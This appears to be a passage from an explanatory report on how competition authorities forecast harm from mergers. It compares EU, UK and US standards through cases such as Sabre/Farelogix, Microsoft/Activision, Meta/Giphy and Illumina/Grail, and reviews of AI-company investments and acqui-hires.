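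The draft repeats that the Commission needs a cogent and consistent body of evidence, and companies must meet the same standard when they claim that a merger brings benefits. Statistical evidence does not rank above documents or testimony. The Commission can rely on a single document if its value is beyond doubt, and it gives particular credit to documents written in the ordinary course of business. Since Birch has no sales to analyse, a candid paper from Alder's board could be the best evidence available.

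Under the draft, a merger can damage innovation if it delays or redirects a project, or if the buyer drops the target's project (a killer acquisition) or its own. The Commission looks at how close the two companies' products are, how many similar projects other firms have, what the buyer plans to do, and whether it cut research or closed projects after earlier purchases. Late-stage projects are easier to assess, but according to the draft, a buyer may have more reason to drop an early one because it avoids more of the development costs.

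Under the draft, the Commission does not have to show that the buyer would shut the project down. A buyer that keeps both products also has less reason to make them compete, so the Commission avoids much of the difficulty with base rates.

For potential competitors, the draft adds to the 2004 conditions a requirement that existing competitors be too weak to restrain the incumbent. The draft is otherwise more flexible. The entrant needs the ability and incentive to enter, but not a specific plan. There is no fixed time limit for entry, whereas American lawyers usually think in terms of about two years. The stronger the incumbent, the more readily the Commission will treat a possible entrant as significant. Because Alder makes eight of every ten pump sales, it would find it hard to argue that Birch was too small to matter.

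### The Innovation Shield

The guidelines also include a safe harbour, the "Innovation Shield", for purchases of small innovative companies and research projects. If a deal meets its conditions, the Commission will in principle not find any harm to competition, so nobody has to forecast what the start-up might have become. The conditions in the April draft depend on where the two companies' activities meet.

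| Where the companies' activities meet | Condition for protection in the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, not even in closely related markets or research | None |
| One company's research project and the other's existing business | A market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
| Two research projects | At least three other firms with independent projects of similar potential |
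| General research capabilities | A combined share of no more than 25% in the field of research and 25% of research across the industry |
| A research project and a supplier's, customer's or otherwise closely related business | A share of no more than 40% in the related market |

Alder would fail the second of these tests on market share alone. A pump maker with 15% of the market would pass if three other firms had pumps like Birch's in development. Even if fewer firms did, the pump maker could use an exception for start-ups, which protects any buyer that is neither the largest firm in the market nor a "gatekeeper", the EU's legal term for the biggest digital platforms. The exception also applies to purchases in closely related markets.

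The exception could cover some worrying deals, although the law firm Slaughter and May described it as "carefully bounded". If one company has 50% of a market and another has 45%, the smaller one could buy the only promising start-up and keep the shield's protection. Customers would then lose the one firm likely to challenge both companies. Without the exception, the market-share limit would expose this deal to a full review. The Commission would accept some wrongful clearances to give founders and investors more certainty about whether they can sell. Many start-ups earn so little that their sale never reaches the Commission anyway, which was the problem behind its dispute over Illumina's purchase of Grail.

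The adopted version may be stricter with technology companies than the draft. Oren (2026), in *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions*, reports that the shield does not cover acquisitions by dominant platforms, including Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. The draft denied gatekeepers only the start-up exception, so they could still use the shield if they met the ordinary conditions. On Oren's account, a platform could not use it even to buy a start-up in an unrelated field. The Commission could clear such a purchase only after an ordinary assessment of its effects.

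## Why have authorities reached opposite answers on the same deal?

Britain's CMA and the European Commission can each block a merger if harm is more likely than not, while American judges need only find a reasonable probability of harm. Differences in the standard alone would seldom lead the three to disagree about the same deal. They have still reached opposite answers in a few prominent cases, once within two days of each other, and we can see from those cases what else affects the result.

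### Britain's two stages

The CMA applies a higher standard of proof in phase 2 of a merger review than in phase 1. In phase 1, which lasts up to 40 working days, officials look for a "realistic prospect" that the deal will substantially lessen competition. The prospect must be more than fanciful, but it can be well below one half. If they find one and the companies do not offer a satisfactory fix, the CMA opens a phase 2 investigation, which takes about six months. The case is then decided by at least three members of an independent panel, none of whom worked on phase 1. They can object to the deal only if two thirds of them find that harm is more likely than not.

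Suppose that at the end of phase 1 the CMA sees a 30% chance that Alder's purchase of Birch would harm competition, which is enough to investigate further but not to block the deal. The possible results of the investigation have to average 30%, weighted by how likely each is, because if the CMA already expected the figure to rise, it should have started with a higher one. If phase 2 will end at either 80% or 10%, for example, there is a two-in-seven chance that it ends at 80% and the CMA blocks the deal, and a five-in-seven chance that it ends at 10% and the CMA clears it. The low phase 1 threshold delays deals by months, including many harmless ones, but it lets the CMA collect evidence before it has to reach a firm conclusion.

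A company that loses before the CMA can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision for legality, rationality and fairness. It can also claim a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, as the law firm CMS explains in *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes*. The Tribunal checks whether the CMA applied the right legal test and had evidence that could rationally support its conclusion. If not, the Tribunal can cancel the decision and send the case back, but it cannot substitute its own forecast for the CMA's.

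### Sabre and Farelogix

Travel agents book many airline tickets through computer systems. Sabre, Amadeus and Travelport each own one of the three main systems. Farelogix, a much smaller company, sold software that let airlines send their offers to agents without relying on those systems. It also sold merchandising software, which airlines use to put together fares with extras such as seats and bags. In 2018 Sabre agreed to buy Farelogix for $360 million.

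The US Justice Department sued to stop Sabre from buying Farelogix. Airlines that could turn to Farelogix had more bargaining power over Sabre's fees, and the department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, said the purchase would "extinguish a crucial constraint", as quoted in Travel Weekly's *CMA blocks Sabre acquisition of Farelogix*.

After a full trial, Judge Leonard Stark of the federal court in Delaware ruled for Sabre on 7 April 2020. The department's main obstacle was a 2018 Supreme Court decision about American Express. Under that decision, a business that joins two groups of customers in a single transaction, as a card company does with shoppers and shops, competes only with other businesses of the same kind. Sabre served both airlines and travel agents, while Farelogix served only airlines, so legally they were not competitors. Stark also held that the department had failed to prove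 the markets its case relied on. But he accepted that the two companies saw each other as rivals to a limited extent, and that Sabre would have an incentive to raise prices and hold back innovation after the purchase.

The CMA blocked the deal two days later, an "unusual turn of events" according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CMA Prohibits Merger That DOJ Tried* (2020). The American Express rule did not bind the CMA, so it could ask more directly what airlines would lose. It found harm in two worldwide markets. In merchandising software, Farelogix was already a leading supplier, and the CMA expected Sabre to improve its own product if it could not buy Farelogix. In distribution, Farelogix was small, but the CMA thought its technology pushed the big systems to innovate.

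In their reply to the CMA's provisional findings, Sabre and Farelogix pointed to the CMA's own survey, in which the vast majority of travel agents had no concerns about the merger. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because agents had little reason to worry about airlines losing bargaining power. Airlines pay the booking fees, and the booking systems pass some of that money on to agents.

American law kept the judge from treating the two companies as competitors, while British law left the CMA free to do so. The difference between "reasonable probability" and "more likely than not" does not explain the opposite results. Without the American Express rule, the American case might have gone the other way. But the department would still have had to prove the markets it alleged, and an incentive to raise prices does not prove that prices would rise.

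No court fully reviewed either decision on appeal. The companies abandoned the deal on 1 May 2020, and an American appeals court then set aside Stark's ruling because there was nothing left to decide. In Britain, Sabre dropped its challenge to the competition findings and disputed only the CMA's power to review the deal. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected that argument in *Sabre Corporation v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021).

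Sabre's victory in Delaware was of little use once the CMA objected, because a company can rarely complete a worldwide deal that one large country forbids. Each additional reviewer therefore raises the chance of a prohibition, even if all use the same standard. If three authorities each have a 20% chance of objecting and judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. They usually see much of the same evidence, so the real figure would be between 20% and 49%.

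### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, agreed to pay $69 billion for Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games. The CMA and the FTC both feared that Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from competitors. Lawyers call this a vertical theory of harm, because it concerns a company's control over something its rivals need.

At first the CMA also worried about consoles. It dropped that concern in March 2023, after new data on players' spending indicated that Microsoft would lose money by taking *Call of Duty* away from Sony's PlayStation. Its remaining objection concerned cloud gaming, in which the game runs on a distant computer and streams to the player's screen. Few people played this way, but the CMA reported in April 2023 that monthly users in Britain had more than tripled in two years, and it estimated that Microsoft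 already had 60% to 70% of the worldwide market.

The CMA's objection depended on several forecasts. It predicted that cloud gaming would keep growing and that Activision, if it stayed independent, would start putting its games on cloud services that competed with Microsoft's, which it was not then doing. It also predicted that Microsoft would gain more from keeping the games to itself than from licensing them, and that its rivals would be weaker without them. The CMA found harm more likely than not and blocked the deal.

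In July 2023, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco refused the FTC's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have held up the deal while the FTC tried the case before its own administrative judge. At that stage the FTC only had to show that it was likely to win later, and earlier rulings allowed it to do this by raising sufficiently serious questions. This test was in principle easier to meet than the CMA's, but Mintz's *Judge Denies FTC's Motion for Preliminary Injunction in Microsoft's Acquisition of Activision* (2023) reports that the FTC failed it on consoles, subscription libraries of games and cloud gaming. Mintz counts the ruling as the American agencies' fourth defeat on a vertical theory in recent years.

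On cloud gaming, the CMA and Judge Corley disagreed most about what Activision would have done without the merger. The CMA expected it to license its games to cloud services in the foreseeable future. Corley saw no good evidence that it would. If Activision would have kept its games off those services anyway, their customers could not lose anything from the merger.

Corley and the CMA also treated Microsoft's promises differently. Microsoft had signed ten-year contracts to supply Activision's games to Nvidia and several smaller cloud services. Corley treated these contracts as part of the market after the merger, in which more people would be able to stream the games. The CMA treated Microsoft's offer of licences as a proposed remedy and asked whether it would reliably prevent the harm. It concluded that ten-year terms would fix how companies could sell the games while the market was still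 taking shape. It found, for example, that the terms did not properly cover services that ran on operating systems other than Windows.

The European Commission shared the CMA's concern about cloud gaming but disagreed with it about whether a contract could prevent the harm. The Commission allowed the deal in May 2023 after Microsoft promised free ten-year licences so that people in Europe could stream the Activision games they owned on any cloud service. It found that the deal would cause harm without these licences, even though the General Court's stricter "strong probability" ruling in *CK Telecoms* still stood.

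Microsoft had appealed to the Tribunal, but it paused the appeal after Corley's ruling and offered the CMA a different deal in August 2023. Ubisoft, another games publisher, would buy the cloud streaming rights outside Europe to all of Activision's existing PC and console games and any released in the next 15 years. Microsoft would have no control over whether rival services outside Europe could stream them. Because this counted as a new merger, the CMA's review started again at phase 1, where a realistic prospect of harm was enough for it to object. The CMA still had some doubts that Microsoft would honour the terms, so it obtained undertakings that it could enforce itself. It cleared the deal on 13 October 2023, and Microsoft completed the purchase that day.

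The FTC continued its appeal after the deal closed. In May 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Corley's ruling in *FTC v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Daniel Collins. Stein and Valera (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Properly Calls to Duty Precedents in Rejecting FTC Claim*, attribute the result partly to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the deal. On their reading, the FTC had no evidence that Activision's games were available in the subscription and cloud markets before the deal, so it could not show that the deal would do much damage there. The FTC dropped its remaining case about two weeks after the ruling.

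The Ninth Circuit, too, reviewed the earlier decision rather than making its own forecast. It asked whether Corley had applied the right law and made no clear error about the facts. Appeal judges in both countries leave the forecast largely to whoever made it first, which is a trial judge in the United States and the authority itself in Britain. If the FTC had been able to block the deal itself, and judges had reviewed its decision as the Tribunal would, the decision might well have survived.

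### Meta and Giphy

Giphy runs a searchable library of GIFs, the short looping animations that people add to messages. Meta, then called Facebook, bought it in May 2020 for $315 million. Giphy had begun to earn money in the United States by charging brands to show their GIFs prominently in searches. Giphy had not launched this service in Britain, and Meta ended the service when it bought the company.

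In November 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy for two reasons. Meta might restrict other social networks' access to the GIFs or demand more of their users' data in return, and the deal removed a possible challenger in display advertising, where Meta had nearly half of British sales. On the second point, the CMA relied on "dynamic competition", the rivalry between companies that invest now in the hope of winning customers later. Under its 2021 guidelines, losing a company that takes part in this process can harm competition even if its entry into the market was unlikely to succeed. The CMA therefore did not forecast that Giphy would probably have taken a large share of British advertising, which would have been very hard to support. The Commission's 2026 draft similarly defines harm to innovation as damage to present rivalry.

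Meta had good arguments that there was little to lose. Its *Main Parties Initial Submission on Remittal* (2022) pointed out that Giphy had no British advertising customers or revenue at the time of the purchase. City A.M.'s *Win for Facebook* reports that Meta's lawyers also cited an offer of only $142 million from Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as a sign of Giphy's limited importance. Meta's higher price can support either side. Meta may have paid more because GIFs were worth more in its larger apps, or because it had more advertising revenue to protect, just as Alder could afford to pay more for Birch's project than the project was worth to its owners.

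In June 2022, the Tribunal rejected all of Meta's substantive arguments, according to Monckton Chambers' *Meta v CMA* (2022). It had "no hesitation" in finding the CMA's conclusion about dynamic competition lawful, according to Privacy International's *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority*. (Privacy International, a campaign group, had joined the case on the CMA's side.) The Tribunal ruled that the CMA had used a permissible test and had enough evidence to satisfy it. It did not have to decide whether Giphy would have become a serious advertising business.

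Meta won on one procedural point. The CMA had blacked out other companies' confidential information in documents it gave to Meta, including the fact that Snap had bought Gfycat, a rival GIF library. Meta needed to know this to argue about how Giphy's competitors and customers would have behaved. The CMA agreed to reconsider, and the Tribunal cancelled the decision in July 2022 and sent the case back. In October the CMA reached the same conclusion, and Meta later sold Giphy.

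Austria's competition court also examined the purchase and allowed Meta to keep Giphy on condition that rival services retained access to the library. This condition addresses the CMA's concern about other social networks, but it could not have restored the advertising business that Meta had closed.

*If the UK CMA Were An Emoji* (Dnes and Day, 2023) treats the case as an example of procedural arguments dominating substantive ones. The outcome supports that reading, because Meta could overturn the decision by showing that the CMA had withheld information, but not by persuading the Tribunal that Giphy's advertising would probably have failed.

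### Should judges trust the authority's forecast?

The case for deference is that nobody in 2022 can check what Giphy would have been doing in 2027, so a judge who disagrees with the CMA has no obvious claim to be right. The CMA's economists have spent months studying the companies' documents and talking to their customers, and they can compare the deal with others they have seen. A full rehearing would take many more months, during which the target's staff and customers may leave.

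A rehearing would also reduce the number of harmless deals blocked and increase the number of harmful ones allowed. Suppose an authority and a tribunal each misjudge one deal in five, and their mistakes are independent. The authority alone would block 20% of harmless deals and allow 20% of harmful ones. If companies could have every prohibition decided afresh, a harmless deal would be blocked only if both bodies got it wrong, which would happen 4% of the time. A harmful deal would go through if either got it wrong, which would happen 36% of the time. Rivals could partly offset this by appealing against clearances, but they have less money at stake and appeal less often. A right to a rehearing can therefore make mergers harder to block without any change to the official standard of proof.

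The argument against deference is that an authority's mistakes may be systematic. People who have spent months building a theory of harm can become attached to it. If their estimates run ten percentage points too high, they will put a 42% chance of harm at 52% and block the deal, and a tribunal that checks only for irrationality may find their reasons sound. An American judge may know less about the industry, but has no stake in the investigation and is more likely to notice a weak step in the argument that everyone inside the authority has come to accept.

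Britain's independent panel was partly an answer to this problem, and the government has proposed replacing it. In early 2026 the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* proposed making the CMA's board more involved in decisions and more accountable for them. Sub-committees of the board would decide phase 2 cases, ending a system of independent decision makers that dates from 1948, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* (2026). In May the government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, and Norton Rose Fulbright reported that the bill was meant to make this change. Keir Starmer's government, which had made the proposals, left office during 2026, and at the end of October the department was still analysing responses to its consultation.

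The CMA supports most of the reforms and thinks more fundamental ones are unnecessary. It had already said in 2025 that it would be more willing to leave global deals to other authorities when their action would also protect British customers. This should make another disagreement like the one over Sabre less likely.

Law firms that represent merging companies have been critical of the proposals. Freshfields' *UK government heralds major changes to UK merger control regime* argues that the panel's "fresh pair of eyes" is one of the last real limits on the CMA's executives, since companies have neither full access to the CMA's files nor an appeal on the merits. CMS adds that earlier governments cited the panel as part of their case for keeping the right of appeal narrow. These firms' clients would gain from a wider right of appeal, but the firms are right that the proposals are inconsistent,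 because they would remove a safeguard and keep the limit on appeals that it had helped to justify. The consumer group Which?, which has very different interests, also found too little evidence for several of the proposals.

In July 2026 the government proposed a broader test for appeals against regulators of industries such as water and energy. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) explains that the Tribunal would consider the merits and decide whether the regulator's decision was "materially wrong", although it still could not substitute its own decision. If both sets of proposals became law, a water company could use that test to challenge a price limit, but a company could not use it to challenge the CMA's decision to block its merger.

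## Can an authority review a deal that falls outside its rules?

Sabre's last argument in Britain was that the CMA had no power to review its purchase of Farelogix. Sabre lost, but a company that wins this argument does not have to dispute the forecast. Alder could probably win the same argument in Brussels. The EU's main notification threshold covers a deal only if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. Birch sells nothing, so the deal stays below the threshold however large Alder is and whatever it pays. A second set of thresholds is lower but also requires EU sales from at least two companies.

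Turnover is convenient because it appears in companies' accounts, so they can tell in advance whether they must notify the authority. It is also a fair guide to the risk when both companies already sell a lot. But a start-up matters because of the sales it may make later, which current turnover doesn't include.

In the United States, a notification threshold determines only which deals companies must report. The agencies can sue over any acquisition, reported or not, before or after it closes. In the EU, the threshold normally determines whether the Commission has any power over the deal. The dispute over Grail arose from the Commission's attempt to get around this limit.

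### Illumina and Grail in Europe

In September 2020 Illumina, the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail for $8 billion, according to the European Commission's *Procedures in Illumina/GRAIL* (2022). Grail was developing Galleri, a blood test meant to find about 50 kinds of cancer in people without symptoms. Grail had no turnover anywhere in the world, so the deal fell below the merger review thresholds of the EU and of every member state.

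Less than two weeks earlier, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, had announced a new way to review such deals. *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission* (Schwager, 2024), a presentation by a Commission official, traces the plan to a 2016 evaluation, which found that purchases of start-ups with little turnover were escaping review. The plan relied on Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities ask the Commission to examine a deal below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens to affect competition significantly in their territory. Lawyers call it the "Dutch clause" because the Netherlands had no merger control when the EU adopted it in 1989. The Commission now planned to encourage requests from countries whose own merger laws did not cover a deal.

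After receiving a complaint about Grail, the Commission invited such requests. France sent one, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it. The Commission accepted the requests in April 2021, reasoning that Grail's turnover did not reflect its competitive importance.

The Commission feared that Illumina would hold back Grail's rivals, which needed Illumina's machines to develop and run their own tests. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2022), no other supplier had suitable machines, and none was likely to in the short to medium term. Illumina could therefore refuse to supply Grail's rivals, charge them more or give them worse technical support. It would lose some machine sales, but these were a small part of its business, and the Commission cited predictions that the market for early detection tests would exceed €40 billion a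 year by 2035. Several rivals were also developing tests that would soon compete closely with Galleri.

The Commission acknowledged that nobody knew how the race to develop these tests would end, and said it was protecting the competition already under way. As in *Dow/DuPont*, it did not have to name the product that patients would lose. But it had to show that Illumina would give up current income from machines for profits that might not arrive until the 2030s. Its argument on this point depended heavily on the market's future size, which was among the hardest things to predict.

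Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 while the investigation was still open, although EU law requires companies to wait. The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) records that the Commission then ordered Illumina to run Grail separately and, in September 2022, prohibited the deal. In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million and Grail €1,000 for completing the deal early. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail, which became an independent listed company on 24 June 2024. Illumina kept 14.5% of the shares.

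Ten weeks later, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to examine the deal, reversing the General Court's 2022 judgment. The Court's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) states that countries with their own merger laws cannot refer a deal to the Commission if those laws do not allow them to review it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL* explains that the Court refused to treat Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for gaps in the thresholds. Companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs a review and who will carry it out. Norton Rose Fulbright adds that, under the Commission's approach, companies would have had to inform each national authority about a deal informally to be safe. If the thresholds miss harmful deals, the EU's legislators can change them, and the Merger Regulation contains a simplified procedure for doing so.

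Three days after the ruling, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the fine and its other decisions in the case. Illumina had challenged the prohibition in the General Court in November 2022, and that case was still pending. In January 2025, the court closed Grail's challenge to one of the orders to stay separate because there was no longer a decision to annul, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-23/22* (2025). No European court ruled on whether Illumina would have cut off Grail's rivals.

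### The same forecast in America

The FTC could act regardless of Grail's turnover, so its case depended on the forecast. It challenged the deal in 2021 before its own administrative judge, who ruled for Illumina in the week before the European Commission prohibited the deal (Illumina, 2022). The FTC's commissioners overturned that ruling in 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Illumina appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

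The FTC had defined the market as the research, development and sale of tests that detect many cancers at once. Illumina objected that most of these tests were unfinished, so nobody could know whether doctors would treat them as substitutes for Galleri. In December 2023 the court upheld the FTC's definition. It held that a market could include products still in development, and that the FTC had enough evidence that Grail and its rivals were already competing to create them. The court also accepted that Illumina would have the ability and incentive to put those rivals at a disadvantage. On each point it asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings.

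Illumina won on a narrower point. It had offered American test developers a standard contract that guaranteed supplies and prices until 2033. The FTC had required Illumina to prove that the contract would preserve all the competition that existed before the merger. The court held that Illumina only had to show that the contract would reduce the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially. A contract that left rivals with slightly slower technical support would fail the FTC's test but could pass the court's.

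The European Commission had rejected a similar contract, also running to 2033, because Illumina could easily evade it and rivals would struggle to detect a breach. The Fifth Circuit sent the American case back to the FTC, but two days later Illumina announced that it would sell Grail. The FTC dropped the case in August 2024, and nobody applied the court's test to the American contract. The European order was therefore not the only reason for the sale.

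### Looking and blocking

Like the CMA, the Commission applied a stricter test at each successive stage of the Illumina case. To accept the referral, it had to find that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly. To open an in-depth investigation, it needed "serious doubts", and to prohibit the deal, it had to find that harm was more likely than not.

Investigating a deal can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of harm than blocking it. Suppose a harmful deal would cost customers €50 million, a harmless one would benefit them by €50 million, and an investigation costs €1 million. Blocking the deal is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 50%. If investigations catch four in five harmful deals, investigating a harmful deal saves customers €40 million on average. An investigation is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, leaving aside harmless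 deals blocked by mistake.

That figure depends on what a review costs the companies as well as the authority. If a year's delay costs €9 million in lost savings and departing staff, an investigation is worthwhile only above 25%. Illumina had to wait for permission once the Commission took the case, long before anyone had shown that the deal was harmful.

The Court of Justice objected that companies could not tell which deals the Commission might examine. An authority can have clear limits on its powers and still need little suspicion to open a case within them. But clear limits are easier for companies to plan around, and the same would be true of AI laws that apply only above a set amount of computing power.

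### What replaced the referrals

After the ruling, the Commission withdrew its guidance on Article 22 and turned to countries with wider powers of their own. Schwager lists three kinds.

Germany and Austria use deal value as well as turnover to decide which mergers they can review, with deal-value thresholds of €400 million and €200 million respectively. The price reflects what the buyer thinks a start-up will be worth, so it can indicate the start-up's importance even when sales are low. But both countries also require the target to do significant business there, and the Grail deal fell outside their rules despite its $8 billion price.

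Spain and Portugal have thresholds based on market share, which can cover a small deal in a concentrated market. But Spain's applies when a company acquires or increases a large share, and Birch has no share to add to Alder's. Britain dealt with this problem in January 2025 by letting the CMA review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and £350 million of British turnover, and the other has some connection to Britain. Alder could meet the share and turnover requirements alone.

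Eight countries on Schwager's list had call-in powers, which let an authority select a deal below the notification threshold for review. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said that nine countries had these powers by June 2026 and another 12 were due to follow (quoted in Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). He said that nearly all the countries with the power, except Italy, had used it only once. Ireland was raising its ordinary thresholds at the same time and expected to stop reviewing about half of the roughly 100 mergers it saw each year. Combining higher thresholds with call-in powers benefits most companies but leaves those with an unusual deal less certain whether they will face a review.

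Italy's use of the power has produced a test case. In 2024 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers divide computing power among AI jobs. Run:ai had negligible revenue, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which found no competition concerns and cleared it in December 2024.

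Nvidia sued anyway. It argued that the Commission's approach affects all of Nvidia's deals (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). It also objects that Italy's powers are "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" and that the referral came too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The General Court heard the case in March 2026 and had not ruled by 18 June.

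The Commission has the stronger case on the wording of the Illumina ruling, which concerned countries with no power to review the deal, whereas Italy had such a power. Nvidia's case is stronger on the ruling's purpose, because a company cannot tell from its accounts whether an official will consider its deal risky. If Nvidia wins, countries can still use their call-in powers, but Gray expects several authorities to review the same deal at different times.

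### Reviewing a purchase after the event

A national authority can also treat a completed purchase as an abuse of market power if no authority reviewed it beforehand. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Towercast* (March 2023), a case about a French television transmission company that had bought a rival in a deal below every threshold. The authority must prove that the buyer was already dominant and that the purchase substantially impeded competition. Showing that the purchase strengthened the buyer's market position is not enough by itself.

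In November 2025 the French authority used this route against Doctolib, a medical booking service that had bought its main rival, MonDocteur, in 2018. It relied on internal documents stating that the deal's value lay in MonDocteur's disappearance as a competitor. It fined Doctolib only €50,000 for the purchase because the law had been unclear at the time. Doctolib said it would appeal.

*Mergers as Monopolization* (Grunes, 2023) describes the American counterpart, which uses the law against monopolies. The authority can compare what the buyer did with the plans in its documents. The FTC used this approach in the case of Synacthen, a drug that Questcor bought and did not develop. Questcor's new owner settled for $100 million and agreed to license the drug to another company.

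Nobody can observe how Synacthen would have fared under another owner, but American monopoly law requires less proof of this than merger law does. A 2001 appeals court ruling about Microsoft requires only that excluding young rivals be "reasonably capable of contributing significantly" to a monopoly and that the excluded firms were real threats at the time. In a 2015 merger case, a judge required the FTC to show that the target "probably" would have entered the market. However, monopoly cases also require the agency to prove monopoly power, and they usually take far more resources than merger cases. By the time the agency wins, the target's staff and research may be gone.

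### Investments in AI companies

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, without taking it over. Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An authority had to decide whether these investments were mergers before asking whether they would harm competition.

EU merger law requires a lasting change of control, and Vestager said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. British law also covers "material influence" over a company's policy, and treats a later move from influence to control as a new merger. In March 2025, after a 15-month inquiry, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to control, so there was no new merger to review. A CMA official stressed that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

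The CMA ended its review of Amazon and Anthropic at an even earlier step, without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not have a combined 25% share of supply. It found that Google's investment did not give Google material influence over Anthropic.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and licensed its AI models, while Inflection stayed independent. The CMA decided that moving a team and its know-how in this way could count as a merger. It then cleared the deal in phase 1 because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and its models were not a strong competitive force. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to examine the deal but withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* explains.

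| Deal | Authority | Finding or result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | OpenAI did too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | No lasting change of control | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, 2025 | No move from influence to control | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI developer | CMA, 2024 | No material influence | Jurisdiction |
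| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | Turnover and share of supply too low | Jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, 2024 | No material influence | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, 2024 | Countries withdrew their requests | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, 2024 | A merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany | Jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of harm | Substance |
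| Nvidia and Run:ai | European Commission, 2024 | No competition concerns | Substance, with jurisdiction in dispute |

Only two of these ten reviews produced a judgment about competition, and both concerned small companies. The other eight are not evidence either way about whether the investments were harmful. Critics of intervention can reasonably say that an investor without control has limited power to suppress a rival. Money from Amazon and Google also helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI.

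The FTC can order companies to hand over information even when there is no merger or suspicion of one. It used this power on Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and in January 2025 it published a study of their partnerships. It reported that the investors had gained consultation rights and some exclusivity, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the money on the investors' own computing services. The FTC described ways in which this could harm competition but did not decide whether any of the deals was illegal.

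### Licences and job offers

Later deals resembled the one with Inflection. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired its chief executive. A month later Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, on a non-exclusive basis and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Google made a smaller deal of this kind with Hume AI, a voice technology company, in January 2026.

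American reporting rules apply to purchases of voting shares and assets, but generally not to non-voting shares, non-exclusive licences or job offers. If Alder took a non-exclusive licence to Birch's design and hired its engineers, Birch could still offer the design to other companies but might have nobody left to finish the pump. The agencies could sue, but they would have to find out about the deal without a report from the companies. Such deals can also have innocent reasons, since a buyer may want the people and not the rest of the business. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

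In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an ordinary purchase for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. That price is far above the American reporting threshold. The EU's thresholds aren't based on price, so the Commission can review the deal only if Hugging Face's European sales are high enough or a member state makes a valid referral.

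## What happened after authorities acted, or did not act?

Once the forecast period has passed, we can check some of a merger forecast against events, but we see only one of the two futures the authority compared. We don't learn what the merged company would have done if the authority blocked the deal, or how the target would have fared alone if the authority allowed it.

An authority that is unsure about a merger can also let it through and sue later if it regrets the decision. The FTC did this with Facebook.

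### Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app, in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases and challenged neither. In December 2020, the FTC sued to break up the company, now called Meta, arguing that it had kept a monopoly by buying the rivals it considered most threatening. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

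The FTC had sued under monopoly law, so it had to prove that Meta held monopoly power and had kept it by means other than offering a better product. The *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) rests only on the question of monopoly power, and Judge Boasberg did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition.

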